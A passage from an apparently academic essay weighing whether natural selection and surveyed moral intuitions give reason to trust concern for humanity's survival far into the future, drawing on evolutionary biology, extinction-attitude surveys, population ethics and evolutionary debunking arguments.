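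In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), the economist Robin Hanson suggested that Robson's result may explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. Ines could use this, since pandemics are among the most widely shared risks.

But a shared disaster leads selection to favour caution only if the cautious come through it better than the reckless. Dormant seeds survive a drought that kills seedlings, so dormancy becomes more common afterwards. The pandemic programme would protect everyone, including people who never cared about extinction and would have refused to pay. If a disposition to support such programmes ran in families, those families would pay for protection that their neighbours got free. Selection among individuals wouldn't favour that disposition, however terrible the pandemic, though it would favour a family that kept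 a secret store of food.

Economists also dispute how general Robson's result is. Robatto and Szentes showed that the contrast disappears in a model where births and deaths happen continuously at rates that don't depend on age. Robson and Larry Samuelson replied that it usually returns once fertility or mortality varies with age, as it does in humans. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes distinguish ordinary fluctuations in birth and death rates from natural disasters, which cut the population suddenly. Only the disasters call for extra caution. Since Ines is worried about disasters, this dispute probably matters less for her than the problem of who gets the protection.

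### Evolved impatience

Selection also acts on how organisms value time, and there it mostly favours the present. William Hamilton showed in 1966 why the force of selection weakens with age. Suppose that people have children between 15 and 45. A gene that kills its carriers at 20 prevents most of the children they would have had, so selection removes it quickly, but one that kills at 44 prevents hardly any. A gene that kills at 70 would escape selection entirely, except that older people often feed and look after their grandchildren. A gene that helps people when they are young can therefore spread even if it harms them when they are old.

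In 1994 the anthropologist Alan Rogers applied evolutionary reasoning to time preference, the extent to which people value later benefits less. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so in evolutionary terms a benefit to the child a generation from now has to be twice as large to be worth as much as a benefit to the parent today. Halving the value over a generation of just under thirty years means discounting it by a little over 2 per cent a year, close to the rate of about 2 per cent that Rogers's model predicted.

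Robson and Samuelson derived a range of discount rates differently, using a model that Robson and Robalino describe. In this model, the evolved discount rate is the population's growth rate plus its death rate. The death rate matters because a person may die before enjoying a later benefit, and the growth rate matters because a child born earlier starts reproducing sooner.

Ordinary accidents and disease killed perhaps 2 per cent of people a year, and human numbers can hardly have grown over most of the past 1.8 million years. That gives an evolved discount rate of about 2 per cent a year. But Robson and Robalino also use birth rates based on the Ache, who foraged in Paraguay, and calculate that a population with such birth rates and no deaths before age 45 would grow by about 5.5 per cent a year. Ordinary deaths would have offset only part of that growth, so something else must have cancelled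 the rest. They suggest rare catastrophes that struck everyone together, such as a 5 per cent chance each year of losing half the population, or a 1 per cent chance of losing 97 per cent. Between catastrophes the population would have grown fast, making early births especially valuable, so the evolved discount rate could be as high as 5.5 per cent.

The higher figure is less well supported. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that the number of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. Other geneticists dispute that finding, and even if it is correct, one ancient crash would be weak evidence for a catastrophe every century. If the higher figure is right, though, it weakens the case for step 1, because the shared disasters that make hedging worthwhile would also have made our ancestors more impatient.

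Even at a discount rate of 2 per cent, a benefit a century away counts for about a seventh of the same benefit now, and one five centuries away for about 1/22,000. At 5.5 per cent, a benefit a century away counts for only about 1/245. Robson and Samuelson's model concerns trade-offs between different ages in one life, so applying it to centuries is an extrapolation. Still, nothing in it suggests that selection gave people special patience about the distant future. Anyone who trusts Ines's concern for the year 5000 because it evolved needs a reason not to trust this impatience as well.

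### How selection can destroy a population

Sometimes selection favours a trait in every generation until the population dies out. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. It can happen because selection favours traits that help individuals reproduce more than others in the same population, whatever the effect on the population as a whole.

In a hypothetical island herd, greedy animals eat 20 per cent more grass than restrained ones and leave 20 per cent more offspring. The pasture fails if the average appetite rises more than 15 per cent above the restrained level. If greedy animals start as 1 per cent of the herd, they pass 75 per cent in about 32 generations. The pasture then fails and every animal starves. Greed was the fitter trait in every generation, including the last. A restrained animal couldn't have saved the herd by eating less, because its neighbours would have eaten what it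 left.

Peter Turchin, who studies how societies evolve, gives the example of the Irish elk, a deer with gigantic antlers that died out about 8,000 years ago. Males fought for mates, and success depended on having larger antlers than their rivals, so antlers could keep growing even when all the males would have been better off with smaller ones. Showing that the antlers caused the extinction is hard because the climate was changing and people may have hunted the elk. But Turchin cites evidence that species with the fiercest competition among males had about ten times the probability of extinction.

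These examples show that high fitness doesn't guarantee a species' survival, and that selection has no mechanism for detecting when a trait that increases fitness endangers the species. They don't show that selection usually destroys populations, and most traits that help an animal survive presumably do its species no harm.

### When whole groups die out

Competition between groups could favour restraint. If there were many islands, the greedy herds would starve and restrained ones could colonise the empty land. Most biologists doubt that this affects genetic evolution much in ordinary circumstances, because a few greedy migrants can spread their genes through a restrained herd. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that it can affect human customs more. Newcomers tend to copy the majority, and neighbours punish those who don't, so groups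 can stay different even when people move between them.

The best figures on how often clans disappear come from a 1995 study of New Guinea by Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, based on ethnographic records. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports that the share of clans lost in each 25-year generation ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent among the peoples studied, with a median of 16.7 per cent. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same study for a lower rate, 10 per cent. At either rate, clans disappeared often enough for selection between them to be possible.

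It would be slow, however. Soltis and his colleagues estimated that a custom that benefits the group would need around 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If clans with the custom never disappear, other clans disappear at the median rate, and the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers, the custom takes about 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from a tenth of the clans to nine-tenths. At the 10 per cent rate, it takes over 1,000 years. No real custom makes a clan indestructible, so the true figure would be higher. Customs can spread much faster when people simply copy their successful neighbours, but then they aren't spreading through the extinction of groups.

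"Extinction" is also slightly misleading here, because when a clan disappeared, usually after losing a war, most of its members survived and joined other clans. Richerson and colleagues point out that the losers' genes therefore survived, so the process could select among customs but hardly among genes. They give similar evidence from Sudan in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The Nuer expanded at the expense of the Dinka because Nuer marriage payments helped to hold together larger tribes, which could field larger forces. Many Dinka then joined Nuer tribes.

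The theory has critics even when it is used only to explain customs. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the evidence, accepts that larger and better organised groups have often displaced others, but finds rather weak evidence that people conform as widely as some versions of the theory require.

Even if the theory is right, it gives Ines the wrong kind of disposition. Clans survived by beating other clans, so the process would have favoured courage, obedience and loyalty to one's own side. Those qualities may help a country organise its response to a pandemic, but they may equally well lead countries into wars that put everyone at risk, and competition between clans would not have selected against that.

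### Which kind of survival, and how far ahead?

Selection between groups also gets weaker as the groups get larger. New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages, which Turchin takes as a sign that whole language groups there rarely die out, even though clans often do. Humanity as a whole has never gone extinct. Everyone alive, reckless or prudent, belongs to the same surviving species, so its survival cannot have made prudent people more common than reckless ones.

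Selection between species does seem to occur where there are many of them. *Group selection update*, a LessWrong forum discussion, gives the example of plants that can't fertilise themselves. Species that gain the ability to do so appear to die out more often, which helps explain why the inability remains common. Humans once had competitors too, such as the Neanderthals, and a defender of step 1 could point to them. But a handful of lineages is a tiny sample, and there is no evidence that ours outlasted the others because its members cared more about the survival of their species.

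Whether selection favours caution about a danger depends on how often the danger recurs. Suppose that a cautious variant leaves 1 per cent fewer offspring than its rival in ordinary generations, and that an occasional disaster kills half of the rival's carriers but spares the cautious. Selection then favours caution if the disaster comes more often than about once in 69 generations, or 1,700 years. Now suppose that the disaster kills every carrier of the rival variant, but comes only once in a thousand generations. If the two variants start out equally common in a population of 10,000, the cautious one will probably have disappeared before the disaster arrives. A smaller reproductive disadvantage would lengthen these intervals, and I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers. But rare dangers have little effect on what selection favours, even when they are the worst ones.

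Selection through family lines also favours helping descendants for only a limited number of generations. In a population of constant size, people have on average two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, so the number of descendants doubles as relatedness halves. A benefit that reached all of them might therefore keep its full value for the family, which Rogers's halving doesn't account for. But family trees soon merge. The statistician Joseph Chang showed that in a randomly mating population of a thousand, after about eighteen generations, everyone who still has living descendants is an ancestor of the whole population. From then on, people who help their own distant descendants help everyone else's equally, so a genetic variant that makes them do it gains no advantage over other variants.

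Step 1 is therefore true only in a much narrower form. Selection has sometimes favoured giving up an immediate gain to survive recurring dangers, usually ones that returned within years or tens of generations. This preserved a variant or a family line, and occasionally the customs of a clan. The year 5000 is about 120 generations away, and the extinction that Ines wants to prevent has never happened to us. If she is right to care about it, natural selection probably hasn't tested that concern.

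## Do people's moral intuitions favour humanity's survival?

Even if natural selection never tested Ines's concern for the year 5000, people might still share it, perhaps as a by-product of loving their children. Step 2 of the argument for trusting her holds that our moral intuitions do include some concern for humanity's long-term survival. Psychologists have now run enough experiments to give a rough idea of whether this is true.

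Most people think extinction would be bad. In a survey of 183 Americans reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78 per cent said so, and when respondents rated how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it, the average was 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. But extinction would kill about eight billion people, which is reason enough to oppose it even for someone who never thinks about the far future. To test step 2, researchers have to separate those deaths from the loss of everything that would have come later.

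### Is extinction uniquely bad?

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war ends human history. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert and colleagues put a version of this to the public, with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills 100 per cent. They lowered Parfit's 99 per cent to 80 to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first two or the last two was greater. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first difference, while someone who cares mostly about humanity's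 future should choose the second. The researchers describe the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

They gave 1,251 British participants one of five versions of the question, then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | Britain: found extinction uniquely bad | United States: found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
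| The catastrophe makes people sterile but kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about the public. The other versions help to explain why. People were more likely to think about the fate of the species when the victims were zebras, and in Britain also when nobody died, which suggests that in the plain version the thought of so many deaths crowds out everything else. (In the American sample, the result for sterility was too close to the plain version to rule out chance.)

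The reminder was a few sentences explaining that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed most people and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction. Everyone presumably knew this already, yet reading it doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. A defender of step 2 can reply that the reminder may have drawn attention to something people already cared about, much as a crying baby draws out parental love. But the people who had Ines's priorities without any prompting were a minority, and they tended to score higher on a test of whether people stop to check their first answer. Schubert and colleagues suggest that deliberation may lead people to find extinction uniquely bad while intuition leads them the other way. If that is right, it counts against an argument that relies on the intuition.

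The most popular version, with the very good future, is weaker support for Ines than it looks, because it assumes an answer to the question on which Ines and Paul disagree. The researchers told participants that there would be no more wars or crime, that nobody would be depressed, and that people would be much happier than they are today. Paul could accept that extinction would be uniquely bad if the future were like that, but he doubts that it will be. In the survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. So ordinary people seem to judge extinction partly by how good they expect the future to be, and on average they expect it to be about as good as the present.

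Two smaller samples gave results at the extremes. Among Oxford students, 37 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version, although a third of the students given that version ranked the three outcomes in some other order and so were not asked the second question. Among people who had chosen reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad, but this group was self-selected, so its near-unanimity is no evidence about human nature.

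### Extinction against hospitals and schools

A government that wants to prevent extinction has to decide what to give up to do so, and here the public looks rather like Paul. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight aims for society. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Health care, which would compete with Ines's programme for money, came first.

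People disagreed a lot about where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation of its ranks was 2.7, the largest of the eight aims, compared with about 2.3 if people had ranked the aims at random. A spread that wide means many people put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom, so there may be no typical view for evolution to explain.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 other Americans about extinction on its own, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant wanted to spend 11 per cent of the world's income on it. Schubert's American participants leaned towards extinction prevention when they rated the importance of funding it against areas such as education and health care. But it came sixth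 when people had to rank specific aims.

People give preventing extinction a low priority even though they think extinction could happen. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought the chance would have to be 30 per cent before prevention became the top priority. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the corresponding figures were 15 and 40 per cent. A 30 per cent threshold is hard to defend, because it implies that a government facing a 25 per cent chance of everyone dying should put something else first.

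Coleman and colleagues tried to shift these priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants began by considering a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. The comparison was meant to show how much larger a risk to the whole world is, and it cut the median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But it hardly changed how participants divided limited resources between extinction prevention and five current problems. In the second experiment, half of 568 Americans spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training didn't change their priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12 per cent to 5 per cent.

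Coleman and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that these priorities are relatively fixed. They do seem to resist argument, since a lesson in probability didn't change them. But they apparently changed with the questionnaire. The untreated groups in the two experiments answered the same kind of question about the same five problems, on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the current problem) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction prevention). They averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, although both samples were American and the surveys took place two months apart. Participants in the first had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may be why they leaned towards prevention. These priorities therefore don't look like a settled commitment to humanity's survival.

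### Leaving something for the next group

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, tested whether people would give up some of their own gains for future generations, rather than just say in a survey that those generations matter. In their game, which the Harvard Gazette (2014) describes, five online players share a pool of 100 units and each may take up to 20. If together they take no more than half, the pool refills for the next group of five; otherwise, later groups get nothing. The players who hold back never meet the people who benefit, and those people can't repay them.

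The sustainable amount, split equally, is 10 units per player. If four players take 10 and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is exhausted, so one greedy player can undo the restraint of four others. In most of the groups that exhausted their pools, only a minority of players had taken too much. By the third generation only two pools refilled, and by the fourth none were left.

The researchers then changed the rule so that each player voted for an amount and everybody received the median, the middle of the five votes. Suppose that three players want 10 units and two want 20. Without the vote, they take 70 in total and ruin the pool for the next group. With the vote, the same players with the same motives each receive 10, so they take 50 and the pool refills. Voting groups consistently preserved the pool, partly because the majority could restrain the greedy, and partly because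 people who would hold back if others did too no longer had to worry that their sacrifice would be pointless. Bownds (2014), in a post also titled *Cooperating with the future*, quotes the researchers' finding that voting worked only when it bound everyone.

This is better evidence for step 2 than any survey. Hauser and colleagues point out that purely selfish players would vote to empty the pool, because they gain nothing from what they leave behind. A majority in these groups must therefore have been willing to give something up for strangers who came later. The experiment also suggests why a society of fairly decent people might neglect its descendants, and why Ines might do better to ask for a tax than for donations. However, a tax in one country doesn't bind the others.

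But the "future generation" was another group of living people who were about to play the same game. Ordinary fairness to strangers could lead a player to leave them 50 units, even if the player didn't care whether anyone is alive in the year 5000. Players also didn't have to choose between the next group and a sick person in their own, which is the choice the pandemic programme involves.

Later experiments suggest that this kind of generosity is fragile. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) used a game in which a group had to raise a minimum sum that would benefit only later groups. Groups rarely reached it unless members could punish one another, and even then they only sometimes succeeded. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some participants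 a 50 per cent chance of passing the resource on to themselves. These participants cooperated more, as self-interest would predict, but the effect disappeared when the researchers played the sound of people chatting. The researchers suspect that the noise made the group seem larger and any personal benefit less likely.

People also have trouble protecting themselves from ruin in a game they play alone. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants earned money over 100 trials, each with a 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent chance of "extinction", which wiped out their bonus and ended their earnings. Every two pence they spent on a trial halved its risk. Protection matters a great deal because the risks add up over the trials, as they do for Taleb's gambler. Participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and went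 extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. Any evolved sense of how to avoid ruin didn't help them much in this game.

### Is it good to create happy people?

Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes depends partly on whether it is good for more happy people to exist. Many philosophers share the intuition of neutrality, the sense that adding people with good lives is neither good nor bad in itself. Jan Narveson summed it up by saying that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Suppose a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy. They may have missed something themselves, but no child lost out, and it seems odd to say they made the world worse.

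One defence of neutrality starts from the principle that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. If a person who never exists can't be worse off for it, then failing to create that person harms nobody. On this view, extinction would still be terrible for the people who died in it, but the absence of trillions of happy descendants wouldn't make it any worse.

Few people are equally neutral about miserable lives. The asymmetry is the view that creating a happy person is neutral but creating a miserable one is bad. This view would help Paul a great deal, because any long future will include some miserable lives, and on this view the happy ones could never make up for them. A few philosophers have argued that the asymmetry therefore favours extinction, though others dispute this. Even people who feel sure that extinction would be the worst outcome have trouble saying why. Roberts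 (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, accepts three points from the philosopher Jeff McMahan's explanation of this intuition, but argues that the explanation is missing a crucial fourth.

If evolution has disposed people to favour births, as some suspect, we would expect most people to reject neutrality. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found that they did. In one of its nine experiments, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale where 4 meant "equally good", adding one extremely happy person scored 5.1 and adding one extremely unhappy person scored 3.1. The two scores were about equally far from 4, so participants also rejected the asymmetry. A second experiment, with 369 Americans, found the same pattern for an empty world and for a world of ten billion.

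People thought that adding a happy person made an empty world better, even though that world had no neighbours to impress or relatives to look after. This result strongly supports Ines's view.

People seem to favour larger happy populations only up to a point. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans to choose between civilisations that would last for millions of years, with plenty of resources and several planets. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but one billion to ten billion. When they named an ideal size for a happy civilisation, the median was 1.5 million. When the civilisations were unhappy, they preferred the smaller one at every size, and more strongly as the numbers rose.

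Participants also wanted more happiness than suffering before they would call a whole world good. When the happiness was like falling in love and the suffering was like torture, they required about 75 per cent of people to be happy, on average. When both were mild and equally intense, the average was 62 per cent, though the most common answer was 51. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, by the Center for Reducing Suffering, cites preliminary data from Caviola and colleagues in which people wanted roughly a hundred happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. The Center campaigns against extreme suffering and has an interest in that figure, but the figure suggests that people who welcome one more happy person may still side with Paul about settling other planets.

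Some of the answers are hard to defend. One world contained a thousand people in the worst imaginable suffering. Another contained those thousand people and a thousand more whose suffering was nearly as bad. Participants tended to prefer the second world, apparently because its average well-being was less awful. Yet when asked in general terms whether adding miserable people could be good if it raised the average, participants said it was bad. Encouraging people to reflect weakened the preference for the larger world but didn't remove it.

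Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, summarises two reviews of this work. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects the answer to change with the options on offer. The other, who was anonymous, doubted that people have meaningful intuitions about choosing between populations, which nobody ever has to do, and noted that in one experiment about a third of participants or fewer could work out that two populations contained the same total happiness. These are serious objections to the exact figures, but they are less damaging to the finding that most people would welcome one more happy person, because that judgement requires no arithmetic.

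### Large numbers and distant dates

People who want to prevent extinction often point to how many people could live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be at least 10¹⁶ future human lives, more than a million for every person alive today. Numbers this large are hard to grasp intuitively.

People tend to neglect the size of a problem when judging it, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In the best-known example, which Caviola and colleagues cite, different groups were willing to pay roughly the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. People also often respond more to proportions than to totals. In an experiment by Daniel Bartels, they preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, although the second option saves five more lives.

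This probably applies to Ines too. If her dread of extinction would feel much the same whether humanity had ten thousand or ten million good years ahead, she can't use it to judge how much is at stake. She might still be right to feel that losing the future would be bad. But she and Paul agree that the future holds both good and terrible things, and weighing them requires estimating how much of each there would be.

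Distance in time seems to matter to people too, although nobody has measured its effect well. In surveys of about 3,000 American households published in 1994, Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney asked people to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save lives later. The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years, or 44 people in a century. If the discount rate had stayed the same after the first 25 years, the figure for a century would have been about 1,300. Respondents therefore discounted the distant future less steeply than the near future, but they still gave a person a century from now very little weight.

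Shane Frederick questioned this result in 2003, showing that different ways of asking produce very different discount rates, and that with some of them people give present and future lives equal weight. Some people who choose to save lives today may doubt that a rescue promised for the next century will happen, or expect better medicine to make it unnecessary. Both reasons are reasonable, and neither implies that future people matter less. The surveys therefore establish neither an evolved disregard for the future nor a firm intuition of equal concern.

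### Who took part

An evolved disposition should appear in many kinds of society, but hardly anyone has tested whether this one does. Almost all the participants in the extinction and population surveys were American or British and took part online, many through the same few recruitment websites. The main exception is the Chinese survey, in which 70 per cent of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, compared with 69 per cent in the comparable American survey. Chinese and American participants also didn't differ reliably in how likely they thought extinction was, or in how likely they thought it would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority.

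That is encouraging, but it comes from one online panel of 143 people. The researchers excluded another 59 for failing an attention check. Coleman and colleagues asked only Americans to rank extinction prevention against other aims, and apart from the small group of activists, only people in Britain and the United States were asked the Parfit question. None of these surveys covered foragers, subsistence farmers or people without internet access, whose lives are in some ways closer to the conditions in which our intuitions evolved. Reinstein searched for follow-ups to the work on population ethics and found none.

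Without evidence from other countries, a claim about how natural selection shaped the human mind rests mostly on online surveys of Americans. Even finding the same answers everywhere wouldn't prove that they evolved, because people everywhere have families and can work out that extinction would kill them.

### What would explain these answers?

A general disposition to favour humanity's survival predicts some of the results, and one experiment supports it quite directly. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues compared a humanity of one million people at a time lasting 300,000 years with one of a billion people at a time lasting 300 years. Participants preferred the longer history, even though the total number of people and their happiness were the same. Neither concern for living people nor a wish for more happiness explains that. The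 abstract describes only a first study and gives no sample size, so this is weak evidence so far. The preference for survival also can't be absolute, since most people in the plain version of Parfit's question cared more about the first 80 per cent of deaths than about the end of the species.

Concern for people who are already alive explains that result much better, and also explains why people favour health care over extinction prevention. It doesn't explain why people think it's good to add a happy person to an empty world. These experiments provide almost no evidence on whether people care specially about their own descendants. The participants in Chang's game had a chance of passing the resource to themselves, not to their children.

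The answers change with the wording, but they aren't random. British and American participants answered the plain question similarly, and the reminder moved both groups in the same direction. A better explanation is that people have several concerns (for victims, for fairness to whoever comes next, for human achievements and for happiness) and that the question determines which of them comes to mind. This fits the view of Cosmides and her colleagues that the mind contains many moral systems and that cues determine which one is active.

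People who share Ines's outlook also don't seem especially devoted to their own family line. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023) reanalysed earlier data and ran five new studies, with 4,032 participants in all. People with strong longtermist beliefs valued future generations more than the general population did, but they also valued people alive today, outsiders and nature more. This looks more like unusually wide moral concern than an instinct for survival, and wide concern for outsiders is what competition between families and clans is least likely to have produced.

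History also gives us reason to doubt that people have a specific instinct to preserve humanity. Coleman and colleagues note that, apart from religious visions of the apocalypse, thinkers began to consider the permanent end of the human species only in the Enlightenment. Ten or so generations is very little time for natural selection to shape a response to a new idea. Step 2 is true of particular concerns, such as fear for one's family and a willingness to leave something for the next person, and these sometimes lead people to want humanity to last. But only about one in five people in the British and American surveys, unprompted, gives the loss of the future more weight than the deaths. Most of the others do so after a prompt that assumes the future will be good, which Paul doubts.

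## Does an evolutionary origin count against an intuition?

Evolution may have helped give Ines her sense that humanity ought to go on, perhaps by giving her ancestors a love of children. On the five-step argument, that history would support her intuition. Many philosophers would disagree, using evolutionary debunking arguments, in which a belief loses support because evolution would have produced it whether or not it was true.

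Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the usual form:

1. Evolution explains why we hold a certain belief about value.
2. Evolution does not track the truth about value.
3. Therefore, we are not justified in holding that belief.

Kahane calls the first line the causal premise and the second the epistemic premise. The same reasoning works outside ethics. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether a mushroom is edible shouldn't trust the answer, because the coin would have landed the same way if the mushroom had been poisonous.

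To debunk Ines's intuition completely, the debunker has to show that people would be as likely to share it if humanity's long future was going to be bad as if it was going to be good. If 80 per cent would share it in both cases, her intuition is no evidence either way. If 80 per cent would share it in the good case but only 60 per cent in the bad case, it is weak evidence for a good future, and someone who started at even odds should become about 57 per cent confident that the future will be good.

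Even then, we haven't learned that the future will be bad. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, distinguishes a reason to think a belief is false from a reason to stop trusting the grounds for it. If a laboratory discovers that someone doctored the results of a drug trial, it loses its evidence that the drug works but gains no evidence that the drug is useless.

The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. If the disease merely drew Marx's attention to something he had good reasons to believe, it doesn't count against his views. A debunking argument therefore has to show that the belief didn't also come from good reasons. Kahane thinks debunking matters most where people have run out of reasons and can only appeal to intuition,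 which is the position Ines and Paul are in.

### Street and Joyce on morality as a whole

The best-known argument of this kind has a much larger target than Ines. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, attacks realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes to them. She starts by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to jump off a cliff, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants.

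In Street's account, selection acted on simple tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and these later influenced the moral judgments that people put into words. She doesn't think that people genetically inherit whole judgments, such as "one ought to help those who help you". If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs fathered by other males, our considered moral views would presumably be different too.

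Realists then have to explain how selection relates to moral truth, and Street thinks that neither possible answer works:

- If there is no relation, people's values are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda and goes wherever the wind and tides push it. It might arrive, but only by luck. Reflection can't correct the course, because people can test their values only against their other values, and selection has influenced those too.
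- If selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, that is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one does better. Parents who felt that they had to protect their children left more descendants because they protected them. It adds nothing to the explanation to say that the feeling was also correct.

Street concludes that realism is false, not that nothing matters. If what is valuable ultimately depends on what we value, it isn't surprising that evolved creatures know something about value. She warns that her evolutionary claims are speculative and that her conclusion holds only if they are roughly right.

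The philosopher Richard Joyce argued for a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality*, also published in 2006. His hypothesis is about the capacity to make moral judgments at all, rather than about particular values. He suggests that people who saw cooperation as a duty found it easier to resist the temptation to cheat, and so did better in the long run. This could have happened even if no moral judgment were true. Joyce imagines people who discover that a pill made them believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo, an example that gave Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* its title. They should stop trusting the belief until they find other evidence for it, even though it is true. Joyce thinks we are in this position with all our moral beliefs, though he would keep morality as a useful fiction. His case remains controversial, and Jaquet (2025), in *Some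 Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, argues that Joyce's reasons for distrusting moral intuitions don't hold up.

Giving up realism would protect only part of Ines's judgment. Kahane points out that debunking arguments have no force against people who think that values come from our own attitudes, so the move would protect her view about how much happiness makes up for a given amount of agony. But her judgment also depends on forecasts, such as whether people will stop farming animals in ways that make them miserable, and the number of miserable animals in the year 5000 doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes now. Buhler notes that an optimist and a pessimist might even agree on every moral question and disagree only about the facts.

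### Singer's narrower target

Other philosophers use debunking to discredit some intuitions and keep the rest. Many people think it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, asks why such reactions should carry any weight if they are only the "biological residue of our evolutionary history". Our ancestors could kill each other with their hands long before anyone could kill by throwing a switch, so an evolved horror of close-up violence would explain why pushing feels worse. Singer (2007), in *Should We Trust Our Moral Intuitions?*, thinks it makes no ethical difference how long a method of killing has existed. But he still accepts the judgment that one death is less tragic than five.

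Singer thinks that the debunking argument doesn't apply to impartial concern for everyone, because selection favours helping relatives and partners, not strangers. Kahane doubts this, because impartial concern seems to be an extension of partial concern, and extending a mistake doesn't correct it. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own garden. A critic could tell him that his garden is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world, but this would be no improvement if counting grass is pointless.

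The belief that pain is bad also has an obvious evolutionary explanation. In *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) turns this into a dilemma for Singer and his co-author Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. If evolution discredits the preference for oneself and one's family, it also discredits the conviction that suffering is bad. If that conviction can be defended, the argument against partiality fails.

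Paul's case against a long future depends on the suffering it would contain. He can't dismiss Ines's attachment to survival merely because evolution explains it, since evolution explains his horror of suffering at least as well. Anyone who wants to reject her intuition and keep his needs a further reason to think that evolution made only hers unreliable.

### Buhler's general argument

In March 2025, Buhler published two posts that apply these ideas to the far future. The earlier one, *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, doesn't take sides between Ines and Paul. It has two premises and a conclusion:

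1. Beliefs about which actions make the far future better depend decisively on judgment calls.
2. Evolution has never worked, even indirectly, against people who make the wrong judgment calls about this.
3. Therefore, nobody is justified in holding any view, other than agnosticism, about which actions longtermism recommends.

Street has to show how selection affected our values. Buhler only has to show that selection didn't give people accurate intuitions about the far future, which is far easier. He compares longtermists' intuitions with the popular picture of aliens as small green creatures. We can doubt that evolution gave people accurate intuitions about aliens without knowing where that picture came from.

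Buhler considers several ways to avoid relying on judgment calls. One is to argue that survival keeps options open, but he thinks this argument replaces one judgment call with at least three: that later generations will be more confident than we are about whether humanity should survive, that they will be right, and that the good done if they decide in favour of survival outweighs the harm done if they decide against it. If people conclude in the year 3000 that humanity should never have left Earth, they can't undo the suffering that has already happened on other planets.

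Another way is to hope that the effects nobody can estimate cancel out. Buhler gives the example of a civilisation that might replace humanity after an extinction. It might be wiser than we are, but it might also be callous, since a civilisation that worried about the suffering it caused would probably expand less. As with Greaves's arguments about population size, there are specific reasons on each side, and Buhler denies that anyone should assume that they balance.

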